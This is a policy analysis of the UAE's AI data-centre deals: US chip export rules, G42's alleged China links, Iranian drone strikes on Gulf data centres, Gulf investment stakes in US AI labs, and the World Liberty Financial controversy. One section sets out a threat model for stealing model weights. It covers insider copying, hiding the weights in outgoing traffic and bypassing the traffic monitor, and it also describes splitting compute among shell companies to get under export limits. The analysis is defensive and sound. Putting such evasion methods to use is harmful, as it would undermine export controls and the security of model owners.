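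In its November 2026 rule on remote access by Chinese companies, BIS restored a limit of roughly 760 H100s. That is equivalent to about 300 GB300s, less than 1 per cent of the chips approved for G42 in November 2025. The limit presumably applies to G42 too, because the Federal Register notice for the July rule stated that approval would not override licence requirements based on how the chips are used or who uses them.

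A Chinese customer could still do useful work below the threshold. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H100s could complete the main training run of the largest K2 Horizon model in about three months:

- 760 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second
- 2.4 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 × 10¹⁷ = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

A frontier model needs far more computing than the limit allows, so the limit restricts the most ambitious users if the operator knows who they are. But a company could exceed the limit by dividing its work among several shell companies if the operator didn't realise they had the same owner. G42 plans to track computing use down to individual tokens. Such records could reveal several clients working on what looks like one large job, but not the owner of a well-disguised company.

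### Copying a model's weights

Losing a model's weights to theft could do more damage than losing a small shipment of chips, because the thief gets the product of a training run that may have cost billions of dollars. Microsoft already runs OpenAI and Anthropic models in the UAE, so this risk would exist even without Stargate UAE.

An engineer with broad access could copy a model's files, an intelligence service could break into the network from abroad, or someone inside the building could tamper with the servers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

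G42's controls on access, staff and network activity are the right type of defence against this. Operators can also restrict outgoing traffic, since answers to users are tiny compared with the model itself. Suppose a site sends out a million tokens a second at four bytes each. A thief who disguised the weights as 1 per cent of that traffic would need most of a year to move them:

- 1 million × 4 bytes × 0.01 = 40,000 bytes per second
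- 1 trillion bytes ÷ 40,000 = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

The thief would do much better by getting around the restriction, for example by carrying out a drive or taking over the computer that monitors the traffic. Encryption also helps, because OpenAI could release the key to its weights only to chips that prove they are running approved software, and recent processors can protect the weights while using them. But in October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the secret keys behind this type of protection from servers they could physically access.

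In Abu Dhabi, G42 owns the building and probably the chips. An American operator can screen its own engineers, but it also has to trust the people who guard the doors, repair the cooling and replace broken parts. The Emirati security services have legal power over anyone who lives there. Just Security argues that protecting model weights has become harder since July because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf.

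Keeping the weights in the United States does not remove the risk of theft. American prosecutors charged a Google engineer in California in 2024 with copying more than 500 confidential files on AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Still, every additional site that stores the weights adds another copy that could be stolen, and at a Gulf site the thief may be the host. Nobody has publicly reported a theft of frontier weights from a Gulf data centre, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a careful thief would leave few traces and a company that discovered the theft might keep quiet.

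### The allegations about G42 and China

Suspicion of G42 predates the chip deals. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Biden administration officials had pressed the company to cut its ties with Huawei and other Chinese firms (cited in Fortune, 2023). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told Fortune that no sensitive information leaked from its data centre link in the United States.

In January 2024 the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. The committee's chairman at the time, Mike Gallagher, wrote that the company had active relationships with blacklisted firms, including Huawei. SpaceWar reported that G42 "categorically" denied the committee's claims about links to the Chinese government and its military industry.

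According to Middle East Eye, the Financial Times reported a more serious allegation in October 2025. American intelligence agencies had reportedly learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, identifies the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17. No clear public evidence shows that the transfer was illegal or that G42 knew how Huawei would use the technology.

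If the report is accurate, neither chip audits nor location checks would have stopped the transfer, because China reportedly received software for improving missile flight. The transfer would also predate G42's break with its Chinese suppliers. Officials in the Biden White House probably knew of the intelligence when they supported Microsoft's investment in G42 in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that one of them, Tarun Chhabra, called that deal a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei. The Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips for G42 less than a month after the Financial Times published its story.

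## Whether the data centres can be defended

Customer checks and guarded server halls protect chips and models from theft but not from missiles. In 2026 Iran attacked American data centres in the Gulf. The damage raised the cost of building there and gave the UAE another reason to rely on the United States.

### The attacks of 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against the Gulf states that host American forces. At about 4.30 pm on 1 March, "objects" hit an Amazon data centre in the UAE and caused "sparks and fire", according to the company's status page, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Amazon soon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the UAE, and that another drone had exploded near a site in Bahrain and damaged it (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage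 Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considers the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud company.

Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the strikes interrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery. Later in March, drone activity disrupted Amazon's services in Bahrain a second time, according to W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026).

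Iran then threatened other companies. On 31 March its Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps named 18 as targets, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and G42 (IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*). On 3 April a Guard general released a video showing the Stargate UAE site and threatened to destroy it if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure, The Next Web reported. Nobody has publicly reported a strike on the site since. The lack of reports is less reassuring because the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down the damage from Iranian drones, according to DW.

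A ceasefire on 8 April did not last. Within hours the Emirati air force reportedly bombed an Iranian oil refinery, and by 4 May the UAE was condemning new Iranian strikes on its territory (The Drift's *Brothers in Arms* (2026)). The United States and Iran reached an interim deal in June, but fighting resumed in July and Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub there with cruise missiles (TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026)). On 31 August Iran said its drones had attacked an air base in the UAE (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Says It Downed US Drone and Attacked an Air Base* (2026)).

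On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon gave up trying to recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two zones, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

### Why a large campus is hard to protect

Ginger Matchett of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, pointed out in Egypt Independent (2026) that data centre operators have mostly prepared for hackers rather than drones. A campus is also a large target that cannot move. The Abu Dhabi campus was to cover 26 square kilometres near Al Dhafra Air Base, according to The Straits Times. American troops at the base may bring air defences, but Iran has targeted it during the war.

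An attacker can disable a data centre without hitting the chips, by damaging its transformers or cooling equipment. These usually stand outdoors or on the roof because they have to give off heat. A rack of 72 GB300s produces about as much heat as 70 electric kettles, so it has to shut down within minutes if the cooling stops. According to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, the strikes on Amazon's sites damaged the buildings and the power supply, and water from fire-fighting did further harm. Replacing a large transformer can take two years or more even in peacetime.

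Undersea cables are another weak point. Much of the Gulf's internet traffic to Europe passes through the Red Sea, where cable cuts in September 2025 slowed Microsoft's cloud service. Repair ships cannot work safely in a war zone. Losing the cables would hurt the UAE's plan to sell computing abroad far more than its service to domestic users, whose traffic does not have to leave the country.

Drones make air defence expensive. An Iranian Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000, according to Robotics Press' *Iranian Drone Strikes on Gulf Infrastructure Force Regional Air Defense Recalculation*, while a modern Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. Firing one is still worthwhile if it saves part of a site that costs $38 billion per gigawatt. The greater danger is running out of interceptors. By early April the UAE's Ministry of Defence said it had intercepted more than 500 missiles and 2,100 drones.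 If the UAE had fired two Patriots at each missile, a common practice, it would have used more than 1,000 in about five weeks. Lockheed Martin delivered about 620 of the newest Patriot interceptors in all of 2025.

The UAE has other defences, and fighter jets or short-range guns can shoot down drones more cheaply. But some drones will probably get through a large attack. Suppose that the defences stop 95 per cent of them and Iran sends 20, at a cost of no more than $1 million. The chance that at least one arrives is:

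- 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

One Shahed could disable a data hall or a substation, but not a whole gigawatt of capacity. But Iran can keep launching them. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* explains that cheap drones let an attacker keep up the pressure while saving its better missiles for selected targets.

### What backup can replace

Cloud companies already plan for the loss of a building. Amazon divides each region into zones several kilometres apart, so that customers who spread their work across zones can survive a fire or power cut in one. The attack of 1 March disabled two of the three UAE zones at once. Amazon said most customers recovered by restoring their systems in other parts of the world, using backups or data they could still reach.

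An AI model is easy to back up this way. OpenAI could keep copies of its weights in Texas and Frankfurt, and a company that saves its progress during training would lose only a few hours' work. Distance would hardly matter to someone using a chatbot in Dubai, because a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel to Frankfurt and back through fibre, while an answer takes seconds to write.

Computing capacity is much harder to replace, because few companies keep expensive chips idle in case of war. If Iran disabled a finished Stargate UAE, OpenAI would need spare chips equal to about 2 million H100s to take over all the work. OpenAI would more likely slow its service or delay some training.

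Foreign backup also helps the host government less than it helps the American tenants. The UAE, for example, generally requires hospitals to keep patient records in the country. It could change such rules, or put copies in a data embassy abroad as Estonia did, and its ministries would keep working after an attack. But while they ran on machines in Frankfurt, say, they would depend on a foreign government's protection and an American company's spare capacity, and would lose the local control that the campus was meant to provide.

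### Construction, money and design after the attacks

Some investors pulled back at once. Pure Data Centre Group, a London developer with a damaged site in the region, paused all its Middle East investments. Its chief executive told CNBC that "No one's going to run into a burning building," according to Ars Technica's *Drone Strikes on Data Centers Spook Big Tech, Halting Middle East Projects* (2026). By September local investors were undeterred, but foreign ones were split between going ahead and waiting, an adviser to data centre operators said in The Nightly's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (2026).

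OpenAI may be among those waiting. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported on 14 September that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus, where it was to be the first tenant and eventually take a fifth of the capacity. The war may not be the only reason, since the two sides could also disagree about price. OpenAI told Reuters that month that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure with the UAE, and it signed other agreements in Abu Dhabi in the autumn. If OpenAI never signed, G42 would have to find another large customer or use the site itself.

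Before the war, it took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE, slightly less than in the United States, according to an article in Just Security. The article estimates that a site in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States if the war caused a six-month delay, raised construction costs other than computing equipment by 10 per cent, and added war insurance at 0.5 per cent of the investment each year.

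The delay may cost more than the insurance. For a gigawatt of capacity costing $37.9 billion, the premium would be about $190 million a year, or a little under $1 billion over five years. If the owner needed to earn $7.6 billion a year above running costs, and had already bought chips that were ageing in storage, a six-month delay would cost $3.8 billion.

The Gulf states can accept such losses for longer than a private developer can. State lending to Humain continued in November, and G42 was still aiming to open the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE in 2026. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, written for the Middle East Institute, Soliman (2026) argues that Iran wanted to create hesitation about these projects and failed. He is right that the attacks did not end them. Amazon, which suffered the most damage, is replacing its equipment in the UAE and Bahrain and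 still planned to open its Saudi region in December. But the pause at Pure and the split among foreign investors are the kind of hesitation he describes.

The largest change is to the design of the Abu Dhabi campus. Besides dispersing the later phases around the country, Emirati officials are considering underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. According to The Straits Times, the redesign includes jamming equipment and interceptors for drones and missiles, and probably also blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling systems.

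Dispersal would limit what a single attack could destroy, but the sites would still be within range. The UAE's mountains are in the north and east, closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. An underground hall would still need large coolers on the surface, because a gigawatt of chips gives off a gigawatt of heat. Smaller sites can handle users' questions well, but they are less convenient for training a frontier model, which works best with very large numbers of chips close together.

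### Whether American assets bring American protection

According to Just Security, some observers thought in 2025 that the Gulf states were buying protection as well as chips. An enemy that has to attack American property to hurt the UAE risks a fight with the United States, and an American president has more reason to defend a country where American companies have invested billions of dollars.

Iran was not deterred from hitting Amazon's data centres on the second day of the war. The Revolutionary Guard said it attacked them because the company supported the American military. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, published by DeepLearning.AI, notes that the American military runs a version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud. American ownership made the buildings more attractive targets, but it probably did not bring the war to the UAE, since Iran was attacking countries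 that hosted American troops and also hit ports and air bases.

This is an imperfect test, because the United States was already bombing Iran when the drones arrived. A country at peace with Washington might be much more careful about hitting an American data centre. But the sites did not give the Gulf states enough influence to stay out of a war that the United States and Israel had started.

Afterwards Washington offered mostly reassurance and chips. In June Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised that American dealings with Iran would not undermine Gulf security (Al-Monitor's *Rubio says U.S. won't do anything that would undermine Gulf security* (2026)). The July rule made American chips easier for the UAE to buy but included no promise of defence. Qatar has no comparable AI campus, but it got a written promise in October 2025, when Trump signed an order under which the United States would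 treat an attack on Qatar, home to the largest American base in the region, as a threat to its own security. Even so, by September 2026 Qatari and Emirati officials were saying that American protection was no longer enough (Euronews' *Qatar and UAE say Gulf cannot rely on US alone* (2026)).

There is more evidence that the campus makes the UAE dependent in a new way. The UAE already needs American chips, and it now needs more interceptors, many of them American, to protect those chips. American forces need the same interceptors, and Geo News reported in September that replenishing American weapons stocks would take five years. The UAE has more choice with air defences than with chips, because it also buys air defences from South Korea and Israel. It has also kept channels open to Tehran, according to RFE/RL's *UAE Seeks To Ease Tensions With Iran*. Salem (2026), in *The US will remain central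 to Gulf and Arab security*, recommends a similar mix of more partners, stronger infrastructure and diplomacy.

The United States has not formally taken on a new defence commitment, but it could acquire one in practice as the campus grows, depending on how easily American companies could do without the site. If OpenAI could move its work to Texas after an attack, Washington would have less reason to fight for Abu Dhabi. Greater dependence on the campus would strengthen the UAE's claim to American protection, but it would also make the campus a more valuable target for Iran.

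Ownership also determines who bears the loss from an attack. Iran's drones destroyed Amazon's property in March, but a similar attack on Stargate UAE would destroy G42's data halls and probably its chips. OpenAI would lose capacity, while most of the $30 billion at risk would be Emirati. Selling most of G42 to American investors would move much of that risk to the United States and give Washington more reason to defend the site.

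## What Gulf investment buys in American AI companies

While G42 considers selling shares to Americans, Gulf investors already own parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Shares in the companies that build the models could be a more direct way to gain ownership than a data centre, since a shareholder does not need a new export licence every few years to keep its stake. So far these shares have earned the Gulf funds a great deal of money but given them almost no influence over the companies.

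### The known stakes

MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, is the most active Gulf investor. It first bought into OpenAI in October 2024, when investors valued the company at $157 billion (Arabian Business, *Abu Dhabi’s MGX participates in OpenAI’s record $6.6 billion fundraise*). It bought more in 2025, first at a valuation of $300 billion (Abu Dhabi Media Office, 2025) and then in October at $500 billion. OpenAI received no money from that last purchase because the sellers were its employees and early investors (Wamda, *Abu Dhabi’s MGX joins $6.6 billion OpenAI share sale*, 2025).

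In March 2026 MGX helped lead a $122 billion funding round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion. MGX has not published its share, but the other investors' commitments limit how large it could be. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). That left $12 billion for everyone else. If MGX had supplied all of it, it would have bought 1.4 per cent of OpenAI, but it shared the lead with several American investors, so its stake was probably smaller.

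In March 2024, a company owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Abu Dhabi's MGX later helped lead a $30 billion round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, joined a $65 billion round at $965 billion, and bought more shares when the company went public in November 2026 (Varghese 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), also joined the $65 billion round (Zawya, *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*). Rahman (2026), in *How Anthropic co-founders and investors are expected to make billions*, names a private Gulf company, the Dubai property developer Damac, among the early investors.

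| Investor | Company | When it bought | Published amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (UAE) | OpenAI | Six times, from October 2024 to March 2026 | None |
| MGX | Anthropic | Several times, most recently November 2026 | None |
| MGX | xAI | December 2024 and January 2026 | None |
| Mubadala (UAE) | Anthropic | March 2024 | About $500 million |
| QIA (Qatar) | Anthropic | September 2025, February and May 2026 | None |
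| QIA | xAI | December 2024 and January 2026 | None |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | Early 2026 | $3 billion |
| Kingdom Holding (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | May and December 2024 | $800 million |
| Oman Investment Authority | xAI | December 2024 | None |

Kingdom Holding, the investment company of Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, owned more of xAI than the table shows, because its large stake in Twitter became xAI shares when Musk merged the two companies in March 2025. Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, so all these investors now hold SpaceX shares. Humain's $3 billion had bought about 1.3 per cent of xAI at its reported valuation of $230 billion, a stake that became roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of the much larger merged company.

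None of these investors appears to have published its percentage stake. American securities rules require a prospectus to name anyone who owns more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares, and the Gulf funds are probably below that in Anthropic. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June 2026. The eventual public version may show whether MGX's stake in OpenAI exceeds 5 per cent.

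### MGX's stake in Anthropic, step by step

Anthropic is the best case to examine because its listing documents set out who decides what. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the fund had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the closing price on 19 November, Varghese reports. That price valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. The gain implies a stake of 1.1 per cent if MGX paid nothing for its shares, or 2.3 per cent if it paid half the closing price on average. This section assumes a stake of 2 per cent.

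An investor's voting power in Anthropic depends on the class of shares it holds. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class N shares have the same claim on profits but no general vote, and their holders are mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google. The seven founders jointly control a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, however many other shares Anthropic issues.

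Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 per cent, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Anthropic's own charitable fund holds about 5 per cent more in Class N shares. That leaves at most 67 per cent of the stock with votes. If all of MGX's shares are Class A, its part of the general vote is:

- 2 ÷ 67 × 49.9 ≈ 1.5 per cent

MGX would therefore have more votes than Amazon, which owns seven times as much of the company. But neither can outvote the founders. Anthropic warned buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

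MGX cannot elect a director either. The founders control the general vote, which fills three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, fills the other four. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but outside investors have no comparable power.

MGX's votes would count for more in two situations. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share's votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's, which would double MGX's weight to about 3 per cent. The founders' share also disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. Class A holders could then decide the three seats, and a fund with 3 per cent of the votes might matter in a close contest. The trust would still choose the majority of the board.

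MGX receives the same quarterly accounts as any other shareholder. Delaware law also lets shareholders inspect certain company records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Neither right extends to model weights, and curiosity alone would not entitle a shareholder to see unpublished safety tests.

That leaves MGX with the right to sell its shares. A large sale might lower Anthropic's share price for a while, but it would take no cash out of the company. So MGX can profit from a Claude model but can't delay its release, change its rules or reserve any of it for Abu Dhabi.

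OpenAI's investors do not choose its board. Since the company's reorganisation in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has appointed all the directors and can remove them, though it owns only about a fifth of the company. OpenAI said that stake was worth more than $180 billion in early 2026. Musk controls SpaceX.

Some investors get influence through contracts instead. Zinner writes that Google and the chip maker AMD, both shareholders in Anthropic, also have agreements that set when it can draw on their financing. AMD's money, for example, depends on Anthropic receiving and installing AMD chips. A Gulf fund could bargain for something similar, such as computing time for Emirati universities in return for a loan. But such access is not automatic. MGX is helping to develop up to 3 gigawatts of capacity in France, where the French AI company Mistral, not an Emirati user, will have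 priority access.

### How American law rewards passive investors

The US government can refuse a foreign investor. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the treasury secretary chairs, reviews deals that would give a foreigner control of an American business. A 2018 law also lets it review smaller stakes in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data if the investor would gain a board seat, non-public technical information or a part in important decisions. On its advice, the president can block a purchase or order the investor to sell.

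An investor with none of those rights generally avoids such a review, which gives Gulf funds a reason not to ask for influence. G42 and the American chip maker Cerebras notified the committee in 2024 that G42 would buy voting shares, then changed the deal to non-voting shares. The committee cleared the investment in March 2025, but in an earlier case, according to Bloomberg, it made a fund backed by Aramco sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip start-up.

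President Trump has since promised faster reviews for investors from friendly countries if they keep their distance from China. His February 2025 investment policy also welcomed passive stakes from all foreign investors. This helps Gulf funds buy more shares, but it doesn't give those shares voting rights.

The US government could also freeze the shares a fund owns. They are property in the United States, and the emergency powers law that could force Oracle out of Abu Dhabi also lets the president freeze a foreign government's assets. In a serious dispute, the UAE would be more likely to keep the use of chips in Abu Dhabi than of shares on the Nasdaq. A freeze is unlikely in a minor quarrel, though, because freezing an ally's investments would frighten other foreign investors.

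### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff in July 2025 that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* published parts of his message. The plan was a change of course for the company. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money when FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, and Amodei had argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

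Amodei's main argument was that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital, because the Gulf had so much of it. He admitted that the investment would probably enrich "dictators" and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought it impractical to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

Anthropic had opposed large data centres in the Gulf because they could give authoritarian governments power over the hardware itself. Amodei thought a purely financial investment would not do this, but could still become a form of leverage, which he called "soft power", because a company hoping for more money may hesitate to offend the fund that provides it. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that he also worried the largest sums might be hard to get without concessions. His answer, which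 The American Bazaar also reported, was to raise what Anthropic could without concessions and "hold firm if they ask".

Anthropic then did roughly what he had described. QIA joined a $13 billion round in September 2025, and MGX became one of the lead investors in February 2026. Nobody has publicly reported that either fund asked for anything beyond a return. Anthropic does not appear to have built a data centre in the Gulf. It is not among the eight American companies on the Commerce Department's July 2026 list for the UAE, although Microsoft runs Anthropic's models there.

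The soft power that worried Amodei is probably weaker since Anthropic went public. The company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each and expected to keep about $117 billion from that offering and a private sale alongside it (Anthropic, 2026). About $71 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, so it does not need more money from MGX soon. Its longer-term commitments, however, come to roughly $900 billion. If revenue disappointed or American investors lost interest in AI, a sovereign fund willing to wait for returns would become valuable again, and it could make its wishes known without any voting rights.

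The downside that Amodei accepted has also become easier to measure. If MGX sold its shares, its $20 billion gain would pay for about half of the first gigawatt of data centre capacity in Abu Dhabi. That money may be the most useful thing the shares offer the UAE, because it can finance the country's own models and data centres if the US government lets it buy the chips. The shares do not give the UAE control of Claude or ChatGPT.

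### What the UAE has spent in the United States

The same funds are supposed to make the investments the UAE has promised, including data centres in the United States to match the Abu Dhabi campus. Neither government appears to have published a running total, so outsiders have to compile one from company announcements.

The largest relevant purchase is Aligned Data Centers, a Texas-based developer. MGX, the American asset manager BlackRock and other partners agreed in October 2025 to buy it in a deal worth about $40 billion. They have since completed the purchase and committed another $5 billion to expand the business, according to Varghese. MGX also owns part of Vantage Data Centers' North American business (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*). It was one of the first investors in the American Stargate venture, but it joined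 in January 2025, four months before the UAE made its matching pledge, so counting that investment toward the pledge would be generous.

At the time of the sale, Aligned had more than 5 gigawatts in operation or planned, enough on paper to match the entire Abu Dhabi campus. But buying a company mostly transfers existing buildings and plans to a new owner. The added capacity comes from the new $5 billion. At Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion per gigawatt, which includes chips, that would pay for about 130 megawatts. If tenants bring their own chips, as they often do, and the building and its power equipment cost $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, it would pay for 330 to 500 megawatts.

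The UAE's broader promise of $1.4 trillion over ten years is even harder to check. At an even pace, about $240 billion would have been spent between March 2025, when the White House announced the promise, and December 2026. MGX's first fund, which invests worldwide, has $49 billion, some of it from other investors. Other Emirati funds also invest in America, and the promise covers energy, chips and manufacturing as well. But those funds were large investors there long before 2025, and without a published baseline, outsiders can't tell new money from money that would have come anyway. It is also unclear whether buying OpenAI shares counts toward the promise, including when the money goes to a departing employee.

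None of this proves that the UAE is behind on its pledge. It still invested in American AI companies in the first half of 2026, while under Iranian attack. But its visible purchases have mostly been shares and existing businesses, and there is little evidence of new American data centres that would not otherwise exist.

### World Liberty Financial

One Emirati investment in the United States did come with board seats, but in a cryptocurrency company partly owned by the president's family. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that Aryam Investment 1, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, had agreed a year earlier to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial for $500 million. Eric Trump signed the agreement four days before his father's inauguration. Aryam paid half up front, with $187 million going to Trump family companies and at least $31 million to companies linked to the family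 of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy. G42's chief executive and its top lawyer joined World Liberty's five-member board.

MGX also did business with World Liberty. In March 2025 it agreed to invest $2 billion in Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, and on 1 May one of World Liberty's founders announced that MGX would pay in USD1, World Liberty's digital dollar. The issuer of a coin like this keeps the buyer's dollars in safe assets and earns the interest. At 4 per cent, $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year for as long as Binance held the coins. Sheikh Tahnoon was on both sides of the transaction, since he chaired the fund that bought the coins and backed the company that owned nearly half of the seller.

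| Date | World Liberty | Chips for the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aryam agrees to buy 49 per cent | Biden's diffusion rule sets a cap |
| May 2025 | World Liberty announces MGX's use of USD1 | Trump drops the rule and unveils the campus |
| November 2025 | Aryam's stake still secret | Commerce approves 35,000 chips for G42 |
| January 2026 | Press reveals the stake | First chips not yet delivered |
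| July 2026 | Democrats have alleged a connection | Commerce lifts licensing for G42 and the UAE government |

In June 2026, Senate Democrats accused Trump of giving the UAE a series of favourable decisions after it invested in his family's business, according to IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) indicates that the UAE's stake in the business has also become part of a lawsuit over foreign emoluments. The Constitution forbids federal officeholders to accept payments from foreign states without Congress's consent.

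Everyone involved denies an exchange. World Liberty says that the sale had nothing to do with chips and that neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in it. The White House says that Trump's children manage his assets and that he has no conflict of interest. In November 2026, Trump said he knew "nothing" about the company (Basis Desk, *Trump Defends World Liberty Financial Stake, Denies Role*, 2026).

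The public evidence shows that the payments took place and that Emirati companies later got what they wanted, but not that the payments were the cause. The New York Times investigated the Binance payment and the chip agreement in September 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other.

There are also reasons to think that the UAE would have received many of these chips without the payment. Nvidia and Microsoft wanted the sales, and the Biden administration had already licensed chips for Microsoft's Emirati data centres. Commerce approved the same number of chips for Humain as for G42 on the same day, although no Saudi investor is known to have bought a share of World Liberty. If the payment was meant to buy quick access, it worked poorly, because G42 waited ten months for an approval and longer for the chips.

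The comparison with Saudi Arabia is weaker evidence than it looks. Saudi state money had also reached Trump's circle, through the Public Investment Fund's $2 billion investment in the firm of his son-in-law, Jared Kushner, after Trump's first term. The July 2026 rule also favoured only the UAE. Commerce's stated reasons, such as Emirati support in the war with Iran, could explain that preference on their own, but they do not rule out World Liberty as an additional reason.

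A conflict of interest can exist without proof of a bargain. The president's family was profiting from a company that Sheikh Tahnoon part-owned while the president's officials decided how many chips G42, another of the sheikh's companies, could buy. The public did not know this when Commerce approved G42's chips, so neither Congress nor G42's competitors could object at the time.

Internal records could show more, especially about who raised the Emirati requests, whether licensing officials changed their advice, and whether anyone at the White House told them to. Democrats have had little power to demand these records while in the minority, but from January 2027 their committee chairs will be able to subpoena them. The administration can fight the subpoenas in court for months or years.

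## When conditional access has turned into ownership before

A minority stake can grow into control. Saudi Arabia bought a quarter of the Arabian American Oil Company, or Aramco, in 1973 and owned all of it by 1980, although American companies had found the oil and built the industry. In the same decade the United States gave up its majority in Intelsat, the consortium that ran the first worldwide satellite network. The result was more mixed for the UAE, whose nuclear agreement with Washington helped it acquire its own nuclear plant in exchange for a promise not to enrich uranium.

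### From concession to state company

Saudi Arabia's first oil contract gave it better rights on paper than the later one that made it rich. In 1923 King Abdulaziz granted a British company a 75-year concession for 2,000 gold pounds a year. The state could buy 20 per cent of any company set up to exploit the concession and name one of its six directors, according to *King 'Abd al-'Aziz' Negotiations with Concessionaire Oil Companies in Saudi Arabia* (Bin Salman, 2002). The company found no oil and stopped paying rent, so the king cancelled the concession in 1928, which left the right to buy shares worthless.

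Aramco's *Our history* dates the company's beginnings to a 1933 concession to Standard Oil of California. The concession gave Saudi Arabia loans, a yearly rent and a royalty of four gold shillings a ton, but no shares. The king could choose among foreigners, and Bin Salman writes that the king turned to the Americans to balance British power in the Gulf. Three more American companies, now part of Chevron and ExxonMobil, later bought into the venture.

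Saudi Arabia shared in Aramco's profits long before it owned any of the company. In December 1950 Aramco agreed to pay the kingdom half of its profits, the same share that oil companies in Venezuela already paid the government there. The American owners lost little, because the payment was an income tax that they could subtract from their tax bill at home. Between 1949 and 1951 Aramco's payments to Saudi Arabia rose from about $39 million to $110 million, while its American taxes fell from about $43 million to $6 million. The US Treasury paid for much of the increase, at a time when Washington wanted a stable and friendly Saudi government.

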